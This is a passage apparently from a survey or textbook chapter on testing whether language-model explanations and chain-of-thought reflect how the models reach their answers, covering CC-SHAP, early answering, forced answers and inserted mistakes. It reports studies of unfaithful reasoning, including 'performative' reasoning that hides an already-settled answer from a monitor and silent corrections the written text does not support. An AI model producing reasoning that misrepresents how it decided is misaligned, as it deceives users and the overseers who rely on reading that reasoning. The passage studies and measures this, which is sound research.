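1. The experimenter runs the model on the input with different subsets of its tokens masked and records the probability of a given output token. The Shapley value of input token j is the average change in this probability when j joins a subset S of the other tokens: φ_j = (1/N) Σ_S [val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S)] / C(N−1, |S|), where N is the number of input tokens, val is the probability and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With p tokens to mask there are 2^p subsets, so the method samples 2p + 1 of them.
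2. It divides each value by the sum of the absolute values over all input tokens. The resulting ratios show how the influence is distributed, regardless of how probable the output was.
3. For an output of several tokens, it averages the ratios over those tokens. The answer and the explanation now have one vector each.
4. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

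Shapley values can be negative, unlike L1 norms. Suppose the Shapley ratios in the five-word example are the invented attributions divided by their column totals, except that the answer's ratio for "indigestion" is negative because the word counts against the label. The answer's vector is then (0.05, 0.075, 0.25, 0.5, −0.125), the explanation's is (0.275, 0.15, 0.35, 0.2, 0.025), and the score is 0.71.

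Parcalabescu and Frank computed CC-SHAP for eleven open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task, in both generation orders. The average scores for a model on a task were far below 0.71, ranging from −0.27 to 0.26 label-first and from −0.37 to 0.35 rationale-first. In many cases, therefore, the models used the input in nearly unrelated ways for answers and explanations. We can't compare these zero-shot models directly with the fine-tuned T5, but their low scores are a reason for caution about its pass. Random masking corresponds roughly to a similarity of zero, so a model with quite weak agreement could do "notably" better than random over a large dataset.

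Chat models generally scored higher than base models. In the label-first order, the chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral outscored their base versions on all five tasks, though Falcon models showed no clear pattern. Scores showed no trend with size between 7 and 40 billion parameters. GPT-2 had the highest average, 0.35, on a task of choosing which of two statements defies common sense. Its accuracy there was 49%, about chance, so a model can evidently use its input consistently even when it is guessing.

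CC-SHAP agreed best with a test that inserts a word into the question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Even so, only 9 of the 55 correlations with that test reached 0.2. Parcalabescu and Frank also examined how such an insertion affected the contributions on one question about reading. In four of five models, the pattern for the answer stayed much the same while the pattern for the explanation changed. In GPT-2, both patterns barely changed.

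Parcalabescu and Frank, who proposed CC-SHAP, count it as an advantage that the test needs no specially edited inputs. But computing Shapley values still means running the model on questions with many words masked, without retraining it, a practice Hooker and colleagues objected to. CC-SHAP is also slow, taking about four minutes per example, compared with three for the paraphrase test. Some other tests need only two runs of the model.

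### Cheaper versions and the choice of attribution method

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, wanted to score some 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers. Shapley values would have taken four minutes per explanation, or about three years of continuous computing, so they used two faster methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly perturbed inputs, and layer integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The researchers tested two small Llama models on multiple-choice questions, asking for the answer first and then sampling five explanations of it.

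Cosine similarity hardly distinguished the five explanations from one another. On one dataset, the averages for the worst and best of five were 0.077 and 0.087. Parcalabescu and Frank present it as a strength that CC-SHAP varies little between runs, even when the model writes a different explanation each time. This may instead be a weakness, since a score meant to judge an explanation should change when the explanation does. Admoni and colleagues preferred *Spearman correlation*, which compares only the order in which the two outputs rank the input tokens (0.5 in the five-word example). On the same dataset, it ranged from 0.05 for the worst explanation to 0.32 for the best. Some of that spread may be noise in the attributions, which one could check by scoring the same explanation twice.

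Scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by no more than about 0.01 on either measure. Admoni and colleagues also trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two explanations, which raised the average Spearman correlation on that dataset from 0.18 to 0.21. However, each model improved mainly on scores from the method used to train it, whether LIME or integrated gradients.

The reason is probably that the two methods don't agree on which explanations are good. They chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but chance would produce the same figures with five candidates. An explanation's score can therefore depend almost entirely on the attribution method, so a published score means little without a score from a second method.

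Others have nonetheless adopted CC-SHAP unchanged. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses it to compare how much each word of an email contributes to the phishing verdict and to the explanation. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses it as a faithfulness metric for quantized models, which store their weights at lower precision. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves call it a measure of self-consistency. They extended it to three vision-language models, which scored lower than text-only models because the image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, especially when the explanation came before the answer.

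In the rationale-first order, CC-SHAP compares how the question's tokens contribute to the rationale and to the answer, but it leaves out how the rationale's tokens contribute to the answer. A model could therefore get a high score by using the same words of the question for both, even if its answer didn't depend on the rationale. Parcalabescu and Frank found similar scores in the two generation orders, although an answer can rely on its rationale only when the rationale comes first. Experimenters have to change the rationale itself to find out whether the answer relies on it.

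## Truncating or removing the rationale

When the rationale comes before the answer, the simplest intervention is to remove some or all of it. If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning, or after none of it, it didn't need the missing part to reach that answer. Lanham and colleagues call this test *early answering*, and most later tests of reliance in rationale-first models use part of its set-up.

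### Early answering

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned on human feedback. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science), AQuA (algebra word problems), LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a text). They sampled 100 rationales for each question. The rationales were short by today's standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

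One AQuA question says that 30% of a fictional people own at least one TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and it asks what percentage of the whole people own at least four. The model's rationale had four sentences. The first two restate the question, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and the fourth names choice (D). The test then runs as follows:

1. The experimenter records the model's answer after the complete rationale.
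2. The experimenter splits the rationale into sentences and cuts it after each one. Four sentences give five versions, from the empty string to the full text.
3. The experimenter puts each version in place of the original and records the model's answer in the same way.
4. Over the whole dataset, the experimenter computes the same-answer rate at each cut.

These tests always compare the model's answer after its rationale is truncated or removed with its own full-rationale answer, not with the correct answer. They therefore show reliance on the rationale just as clearly when the full-rationale answer is wrong as when it is right.

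Lanham and colleagues get one number per dataset by plotting the same-answer rate against the share of the rationale kept and taking the area over the curve (AOC). Suppose the rates are 50, 60, 70, 90 and 100% when the model sees 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the rationale. By the trapezoid rule, the four strips under the curve have average heights of 55, 65, 80 and 95%. Their mean is 73.75%, so the area under the curve is about 0.74 and the AOC is about 0.26. Lanham and colleagues compute an AOC for each rationale length and average them, weighting each length by how often it occurs.

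In practice, AOC stays well below 1 because a model that is guessing will still match its final answer some of the time. If a model guesses evenly among five options until it reads the last of four sentences, its same-answer rate is 20% with zero to three sentences and 100% with all four, which gives an AOC of 0.70. With two options, the AOC is only 0.44. AOCs from tasks with different numbers of options therefore aren't directly comparable. Longer rationales also slightly raise the maximum AOC.

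Lanham and colleagues mention that the model almost always states its answer near the end of the rationale, so the final cut often removes only a sentence like "The correct answer is choice (D)". A drop at that point may only mean that the model had been copying the letter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports similar behavior in small Qwen 2.5 models, which tend to read the stated answer off a completed rationale rather than follow its steps again. It would be sensible to report the curve both with and without the sentence that states the answer.

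### Results on eight tasks

| Task | AOC | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.28 |
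| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.77 |

The differences between tasks are large. On the three science datasets, the rationale changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed more than 60% of answers, and the model rarely settled on its final answer before the last two sentences, which is what one would expect if it was actually doing the algebra in the text. (Inserting mistakes instead of truncating ranks the tasks almost identically.)

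Lanham and colleagues were surprised that AOC had so little to do with the gain in accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC but gains only one point, while HellaSwag loses almost five points and has the same AOC as MMLU. The gain is a net figure, so rationales can change many answers without improving accuracy much. For example, if rationales turn 15 out of 100 answers from wrong to right and another 14 from right to wrong, then 29 answers depended on the rationale, but accuracy rose by only one point.

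AOC does track the model's accuracy without a rationale. Across the eight tasks, the correlation is −0.94, or −0.95 without AQuA. AOC's correlation with the gain in accuracy is 0.72, but it falls to −0.10 without AQuA. Lanham and colleagues don't report these correlations, which are calculated from the table above. They do suggest that the model relies on the rationale for AQuA and LogiQA because it can't do those tasks without one. Eight tasks is a small sample, but the strong correlation with accuracy without a rationale suggests that much of what AOC measures is the difficulty of the questions.

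### Removing the whole rationale, and the claim about model size

Early answering requires running the model once for every cut. A version that takes less compute uses only the first point on the curve, comparing the answer given with no rationale to the answer given with the complete one. Lanham and colleagues found that this comparison predicted the AOC ranking of the tasks well, and they used it alone to study model size in a series of assistants with 810 million to 175 billion parameters.

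On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it changed its answer more often than any other size. The same-answer rate therefore typically falls as models grow to 13B and rises after that. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from their rationales, and Lanham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they weren't yet able to use them.

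Lanham and colleagues also tested models of different sizes on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model had to write the sum instead of picking a multiple-choice answer. Larger models more often gave the same sum with and without written reasoning, and so did a model of any given size when the problems were easier. They concluded that only models of a certain capability, and no higher, produce faithful reasoning on a given task, so someone who needs faithful explanations might have to use a less capable model than the best one available.

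It is surprising to base that recommendation on whether an answer changes. The underlying observation is plausible, since a model that can add 264 and 964 internally doesn't need to write down the steps. But the test measures whether the model needed the rationale, and a rationale it didn't need could still be accurate. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that predictions stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already held a strong belief about the answer, while unfaithful rationales were more common where its beliefs were weak.

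### The replication, and the correction for letter preference

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with and without the rationale on open models. They tested Llama 2 chat models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 models (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia models fine-tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion).

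The results had the same general shape but not the same turning point. The Pythia curve turned at about 1 billion parameters. Larger Llama 2 models repeated their answers more often, so any turning point must lie below 7 billion. On addition, the 13B Llama 2 changed its answer most for both two-digit and three-digit numbers, but with only three sizes, a curve can turn only at the middle one. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own. Its numbers also need checking, because the published results for the original option order give the 77-million, 2.85-billion and 11.3-billion models identical figures on ARC Easy to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

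Llama 2 has exceptions too. When the options were shuffled once and kept in the same order for both runs, the 70B model repeated its answers more often than the 7B model on six of the eight tasks, but less often on AQuA and MMLU. Rationales helped the 70B model most on those two tasks, by 10 and 12 points. Size seems to matter mainly because larger models can do without the rationale, and the trend disappears where the rationale still helps.

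The smallest models repeat their answers for a simpler reason. Every correct answer in the original TruthfulQA file is option A, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia scored 100% on it without a rationale because it answered "A" to every question. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%. Such a model almost always gives the same answer with and without a rationale, so its reasoning counts as entirely post-hoc on a test that measures answer changes.

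To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divide by the model's tendency to repeat a letter:

S = share of questions with the same answer with and without a rationale

N = share of questions on which the model, answering without a rationale, picks the same letter after the options have changed places at random

normalized score = S / N

They call S "unfaithfulness", so a higher score is supposed to be worse. They report that normalizing made the weak models' high scores low and flattened the Pythia curve. Over all models and tasks, accuracy with a rationale explained almost none of the variation in S (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalized score (R² = 0.74). They argue from this that the measure may reflect little more than accuracy.

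It helps to try the formula on some imaginary models, with four options per question:

| Model | S | N | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Picks a random letter every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Follows the content, and the rationale never changes its answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Follows the content, and the rationale changes 40% of its answers | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

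A model that follows the content picks the same option wherever it appears. After a random shuffle, that option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the model's N is 0.25 and dividing by N multiplies its score by four. The model that always answers "A" keeps its score of 1.0. The formula as printed can't lower any score, because N is never more than 1. The weak models' scores can only have become low relative to those of the good models, which went up.

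The ranking is also wrong if the aim is to measure reliance. The model that always says "A" doesn't rely on its rationale at all, yet it gets a better score than a model whose rationale changes 40% of its answers. The uncorrected rate of 1.0 correctly reflected the first model's lack of reliance, even though letter preference explains it.

Bentham and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy. They shuffled the options between the run without a rationale and the run with one, and counted a match only when the model picked the same content. On ARC Easy, the same-answer rate fell from 99% to 25%, which is chance, for the smallest Pythia, but only from 91% to 89% for the largest Llama 2. They preferred the division because shuffling between runs changes two things at once. That's a fair objection, but the shuffled rate is at least an interpretable percentage, and it is even more tightly related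 to accuracy, with an R² of 0.862.

### How much of the correlation is built in

Some of that relation has to be there whatever the rationales do. If a model is right 90% of the time without a rationale and 90% of the time with one, both answers must be right, and therefore the same, on at least 80% of the questions. In general the same-answer rate is at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one. Even if being right in one run had nothing to do with being right in the other, two runs with accuracies a and b on questions with k options would agree at a rate of about

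a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

where the second term covers the cases in which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Applying this to the 70B Llama 2 gives the table below. The accuracies and observed rates come from Bentham and colleagues, and the other columns were calculated here from their figures. TruthfulQA is omitted because its questions have different numbers of options.

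| Task | Accuracy without / with rationale | Lowest possible same-answer rate | Rate expected from accuracy alone | Observed rate | Share of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93% / 91% | 84% | 85% | 91% | 41% |
| ARC Challenge | 78% / 75% | 53% | 60% | 77% | 42% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% / 73% | 53% | 60% | 74% | 35% |
| HellaSwag | 74% / 57% | 31% | 46% | 66% | 37% |
| MMLU | 53% / 64% | 17% | 40% | 56% | 27% |
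| LogiQA | 42% / 40% | 0% | 28% | 59% | 42% |
| AQuA | 28% / 38% | 0% | 22% | 37% | 19% |

The last column shows the increase from the expected rate to the observed rate as a share of the gap between the expected rate and 100%. On ARC Easy, for example, the increase is 6 points out of a possible 15.

LogiQA and ARC Easy do not differ relative to what accuracy alone would produce, although their observed same-answer rates (59% and 91%) seem to show that the model relies on its rationale far more on LogiQA. Only MMLU and AQuA stand out, and those are again tasks where the rationale helped a good deal. Much of the correlation with accuracy is therefore built in, at least for models that can do the tasks. Normalizing strengthens the correlation, because N falls as a model gets better at following the content, which raises the scores of accurate models a second time. The uncorrected R² was close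 to zero only because the letter-bound Pythia models combine chance accuracy with same-answer rates near 100%.

This calculation is rough because it wrongly assumes that all questions are equally hard and all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Questions that are easy without a rationale are usually easy with one, which pushes agreement above the expected rate even if the model uses all of its reasoning. Still, the calculation shows that a raw same-answer rate is hard to interpret without the two accuracies.

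The fall in same-answer rates among small models may be partly due to a fading preference for certain answer letters, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this because Lanham and colleagues' small models are not public. The rise among large models is at least partly due to higher accuracy. A large model's answer still depends less on its rationale on these tasks, since it would have given the same answer anyway, but these results do not show that size itself makes rationales less faithful. To separate size from accuracy, one could use the addition problems, give larger models longer sums until every model does equally well without working, and then compare how often the working changes the answer.

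### Forced answers in reasoning models

All the models so far wrote a few sentences at most, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens. The experimenter cuts this text at some point, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and starts the answer for the model with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Doing this after every sentence shows how the answer develops over the whole text. (A model that has always finished its reasoning may find the cut text unfamiliar, which complicates all of the results below.)

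The crudest test again compares answers with and without a rationale. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, ran it on five multiple-choice datasets, most of them chosen because earlier work had found that rationales barely help there. With a rationale, two models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, changed their initial answer in 24% of cases. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed theirs in 25%, and *distilled* models, which learned to reason by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65%. Models of similar size and often similar final accuracy can therefore differ more than twofold in how often they change their answers, so training matters as well as size.

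Lewis-Lim and colleagues also plotted the probability of the final answer after each step of the rationale, since this may change along the way even when the model ends with the answer it started with. For instruction-tuned models, the probability stayed mostly flat, except on hard tasks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For QwQ-32B it changed noticeably even when the answer stayed the same, while for Qwen3-32B it mostly didn't. In the distilled models, the probability often jumped near the end, frequently at the very last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the entire rationale, but the probability could also jump because the last step states the answer.

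Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made three Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The answer changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, but almost never when the model only had to choose a software tool.

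Datta and colleagues also show that the point at which a model settles on an answer depends heavily on how "settled" is defined. Suppose the forced answers after successive sentences are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D. The answer changes three times, but B lasted for only one sentence and probably reflects where the rationale was cut more than what the model favored. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, they counted about three such brief flips per rationale. A single flip at the second-to-last sentence would make a model that had held its answer for fifty sentences appear to have decided at the last moment. They therefore accept a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences in a row. Researchers who report when a model settles should state whether they used such a filter and how many sentences it required.

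Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, instead measure the model's confidence in its answer after every sentence and call the sentence with the largest increase the *commitment boundary*. Some sentence will always have the largest increase, even if confidence rises gradually, so the size of the jump matters. In gpt-oss-20b, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the second-largest. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

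For these figures, Scalena and colleagues left out every case in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for finding the sentence that leads the model to the correct answer, but it means that 13–23% is not an estimate for rationales in general. In the excluded cases, the answer is most likely to have been settled before the first sentence.

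They call everything after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To check this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 50% of the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

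The two conditions clearly differ, but the 72% doesn't fit the word "epiphenomenal" well, since changing only the supposedly idle text changed more than a quarter of the answers. That text can therefore influence the answer, even though truncation shows that the model doesn't need it. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the model had no later text in which to recover from the errors before the boundary.

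### Comparing the forced answer with what the text reveals

An early answer is more worrying if the text continues as though the model were undecided. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call such reasoning *performative*. They compared forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with the output of a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached. If the forced answer is right long before the monitor can identify it, the model has settled on an answer that the text doesn't yet reveal.

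Their measure is the difference in how fast the forced answers and the monitor's verdicts approach the final answer as the reasoning goes on. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.505 on MMLU, where most questions test recall, and 0.010 on GPQA. On MMLU the model could usually give its final answer from the start, while the monitor could identify that answer only after reading more of the reasoning. On GPQA both started near chance and improved together. The gap between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.334 on MMLU and 0.185 on GPQA.

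Boppana and colleagues find that task difficulty matters most, while Scalena and colleagues find that model family does. The selection of cases may explain much of the disagreement, because excluding every question that a model can answer without reasoning removes most of the questions that make a dataset easy.

Forced answers can also lag behind what the model has already worked out. Boppana and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes got better as the reasoning went on, while the forced answers hardly improved. The forcing prompt failed to bring out information that was in the activations, possibly because the model would never have written that prompt itself. If the experimenter can force an answer early, that is decent evidence that the model could have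 stopped there, but failing to force one is weaker evidence that the model hadn't decided.

Not every model settles on its answer early. *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after each step of their solutions to GSM8K arithmetic word problems. On problems they eventually got right, they could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. Guessing a number is much harder than guessing one letter out of four, and small models can't do much arithmetic without writing out the steps. Both facts fit the pattern in the AOC table, where reliance is highest when a model can't reach the answer without the rationale.

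### Two mistakes to avoid

Some papers report accuracy after truncation instead of the same-answer rate, usually because their goal is to save tokens. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75, 50 or 25% of the reasoning and then prompted for an answer. With 75% of the text, the models lost almost no accuracy. But some wrong answers became right, and this happened more often when less of the reasoning was kept. Stable accuracy can therefore hide answers that changed in both directions, as LogiQA's one-point gain did, so it shouldn't be read as evidence that the removed text had no influence.

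A token limit can also truncate rationales by accident. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested whether longer reasoning stops a model from committing to a wrong answer, such as walking to a car wash. In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to help, with wrong commitments in 45–95% of cases depending on the condition. But in 31 of the 35 cases without any commitment, the limit had cut the model off mid-reasoning, so there was no answer to score. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, none of the 210 outputs were cut off, the rate of wrong commitments was 85–100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. The researchers noticed the problem only because they read the raw outputs. Before truncating rationales on purpose, an experimenter should check that every original is complete.

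### What truncation can't locate

Truncation always removes the end of a rationale, so it can find the point after which the remaining text no longer affects the answer, but it can't show which earlier sentences mattered. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates the causal contribution of each step separately, mostly in mathematics and with a method described as approximate in its limitations section. It finds that the few steps that influence the answer are often scattered among others that barely do. An early sentence may therefore have as little effect as a late one, which truncation can't detect. To test for this, the experimenter has to change the sentence itself and leave the text before it in place.

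## Inserting mistakes into the rationale

If a model's answer follows from its rationale, a mistake in the rationale should often change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this by adding a mistake to one sentence of the rationale and letting the model continue from there. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than after truncation, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

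### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues used the same assistant, questions and rationales as in their truncation test. Each edit takes five steps:

1. The experimenter picks one sentence of the rationale.
2. A base model, meaning one without any training as an assistant, writes a new version of the sentence with at least one mistake. It sees three worked examples, the question with its options, and the original sentence, but not the rest of the rationale. It may write at most 30 tokens.
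3. The experimenter keeps the sentences before the chosen one, adds the mistaken version and discards everything after it.
4. The tested model continues the rationale from that point.
5. The experimenter asks for the answer as before and checks whether it matches the original one.

In the AQuA question about TV owners, the base model changed the share of owners with at least four TVs from 24% to 20% in the rationale's second sentence. The tested model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and changed its answer from 7.2% (D) to 4.67% (C).

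The choice of (C) is odd, because 6 is closer to 7.2 than to 4.67. Lanham and colleagues report that the model often picks the closest option when it arrives at a number that isn't listed, and they give this item as an example. If the model had done so here, it would have answered (D) again, and the test would have counted the rationale as ignored even though the model had followed the mistake exactly. Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of small errors in this way, so it is safer to insert errors large enough to lead to a different option, or to ask for the number itself.

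### Results on eight tasks

The AOCs were 0.52 on AQuA, 0.31 on LogiQA, 0.23 on HellaSwag, 0.21 on MMLU, 0.20 on TruthfulQA, 0.15 on OpenBookQA, 0.11 on ARC Challenge and 0.07 on ARC Easy. Each is 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the AOC for truncation on the same task.

One likely reason is that a mistake pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while truncation only withholds text. But the model also rewrites the rest of its rationale, with some randomness, so its answer can change even if the mistake had no effect. This is a particular worry on AQuA, where the model is right only 43% of the time and two rationales for the same question probably often lead to different answers. An experimenter can measure how often this happens by also letting the model continue from the original sentence.

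Poor-quality mistakes, by contrast, could make the reported rate of answer changes too low. Lanham and colleagues informally estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. If the other 20% never changed an answer, the rate among the plausible mistakes would be a quarter higher than the reported rate.

### Three reasons for an unchanged answer

When a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its rationale, the mistake may have been irrelevant, the model may have corrected it in writing, or the model may have given the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A same-answer rate counts all three cases together.

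Irrelevant mistakes are easy to insert by accident. In one example from the base model's prompt, Marla completes 32 laps an hour and Nick completes 12, and the question asks how many minutes it takes until she has completed 5 more laps than he has. She gains 20 laps an hour, so the answer is 15 minutes. The mistaken sentence changes the lap counts to 30 and 10 and gives the difference as 15. A model that uses the 15 gets 20 minutes, which is another of the answer options. But a model that redoes the subtraction gets 30 − 10 = 20, and therefore the original answer, even though both lap counts are wrong.

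Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, ran an early test of this kind on GSM8K word problems. Gao took rationales that had led to a correct answer, changed a random number in each by at most 3, deleted everything after that number, and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer in 68% of cases, a base version of GPT-4 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 in 33%. With 100 cases per model, the margin of error is about nine points, so the results show no clear difference between GPT-4 and its base version. Lanham and colleagues later suggested that base models might follow inserted mistakes more readily.

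GPT-4 recovered from the altered number 65% of the time even on problems that it got wrong when it had to answer immediately. It needed to write something to solve these problems, yet a wrong number in the text usually didn't mislead it. In the comments on Gao's post, a reader suggested that the model may treat the number as a typo and carry on with the one it expected, as people often do when they read.

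### Written and silent recovery

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted cases where a model recovered from an inserted error by hand in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four datasets of math word problems, starting from 300 correctly answered problems for each model and dataset. They kept only rationales without mistakes or unnecessary steps and removed every inserted error irrelevant to the answer, such as a changed step number, so an unchanged answer always meant that the model had recovered.

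One problem asks how many legs three spiders have, and the altered rationale breaks off at "3 x 8 = 22". A model can recover in writing by admitting the mistake, redoing the multiplication, or stating 24 right after the 22. In a silent recovery, it continues "22 legs. So, there are 24 spider legs in total." The text then no longer supports the answer, and the model corrected 22 to 24 outside the text.

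Yee and colleagues call written recoveries faithful and silent ones unfaithful. They use "faithful" to mean that the text gives a valid argument for the conclusion, but such an argument may not describe how the model reached it. A model could correct the mistake internally and then write out a correct calculation that played no part in its answer. The terms "written" and "silent" are safer because they describe only what is in the text.

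To see whether models recover more often from obvious errors, Yee and colleagues raised one number in each rationale by either 1 or 101. On GSM8K, the results were:

| Model | Number raised by | Recovered | In writing | Silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
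| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered from small errors at fairly similar rates, but GPT-4 mostly corrected the error in writing, while Claude 3 Opus almost always recovered without doing so. The same-answer rate alone does not show this difference, even though a reader could follow most of GPT-4's corrected rationales and hardly any of Claude's.

Yee and colleagues conclude that written and silent recoveries have distinct mechanisms, because they respond differently to the size of the error. Their summary overstates this difference by saying that whatever made one kind more common made the other less common. In Llama 3, both became more common when the error was larger. The result for GPT-4 also depends on how one counts incoherent text. In some cases the model wrote a stray fragment after the wrong number, such as "4 legs" after the 22, and the researchers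 counted these as silent recoveries. Without them, GPT-4's silent recoveries on GSM8K didn't fall (6.1% for small errors and 6.6% for large ones). The researchers repeated their analysis without these cases and found that the effect of error size over all four datasets remained.

Silent recovery also occurs in reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the models' reasoning to study what it calls hidden self-correction.

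### How the choice of mistake changes the result

The size of the error also matters. In the table, Llama 3 kept its answer 32% of the time after a small error and 79% of the time after a large one. An experimenter who inserted large errors to make the test tougher would conclude that Llama 3 mostly ignores its rationale, when the model may only have detected those errors more easily.

The kind of error matters even more. Yee and colleagues compared three kinds in GPT-4:

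- A copying error changes a number that already appeared correctly. One question says that each acre produces 5 tons of grapes, and the altered rationale says 7.
- A calculation error changes a number where it first appears, as in 60 / 4 = 16.
- A propagated error changes a calculated number and also its next appearance. In one rationale, $100 + $25 becomes $123, and the next step starts from $123 again.

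On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of copying errors, 79% of calculation errors and 26% of propagated errors. It therefore appears to disregard its rationale almost completely or to follow it most of the time, depending on which numbers the experimenter changes. The question still contains the right number after a copying error, whereas after a propagated error the wrong number appears twice in the text and the right one doesn't appear at all. Gao had noticed a related problem: if a model combines evidence from several places in its context, effectively going with the majority, changing one of them does little even if all of them matter.

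Another reader of Gao's post pointed out that a recovery from a copying error is thus weak evidence that the rationale doesn't matter. Looking up a number takes almost no computation, so we should expect the model to correct such errors. The reader proposed weighting each edit by how much computation the model needs to restore the original value. Nobody has a general way to measure that, but an experimenter can at least report copying and calculation errors separately. The change from 24% to 20% in the TV question was a copying error, and the model followed it even though the correct figure was in the question.

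Typos in the text before the error can also affect the result. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random letters or other non-numerical characters there, Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, and nearly all of these recoveries were silent. This fits the idea that models treat wrong numbers as typos, since another typo is more likely in a text that already has many. Typos introduced by careless editing can therefore make a model look less reliant on its rationale. Telling the models to notice and fix mistakes had a smaller effect on recovery overall, though Claude's written recoveries on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%.

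Inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make themselves. Yee and colleagues examined 74 rationales in which GPT-4 had made its own mistakes, and only 7 contained a calculation error that carried through to later steps. They rightly take this as a sign that such errors occur naturally, but over 90% of the faulty rationales went wrong in some other way.

### Harder tasks and other kinds of mistakes

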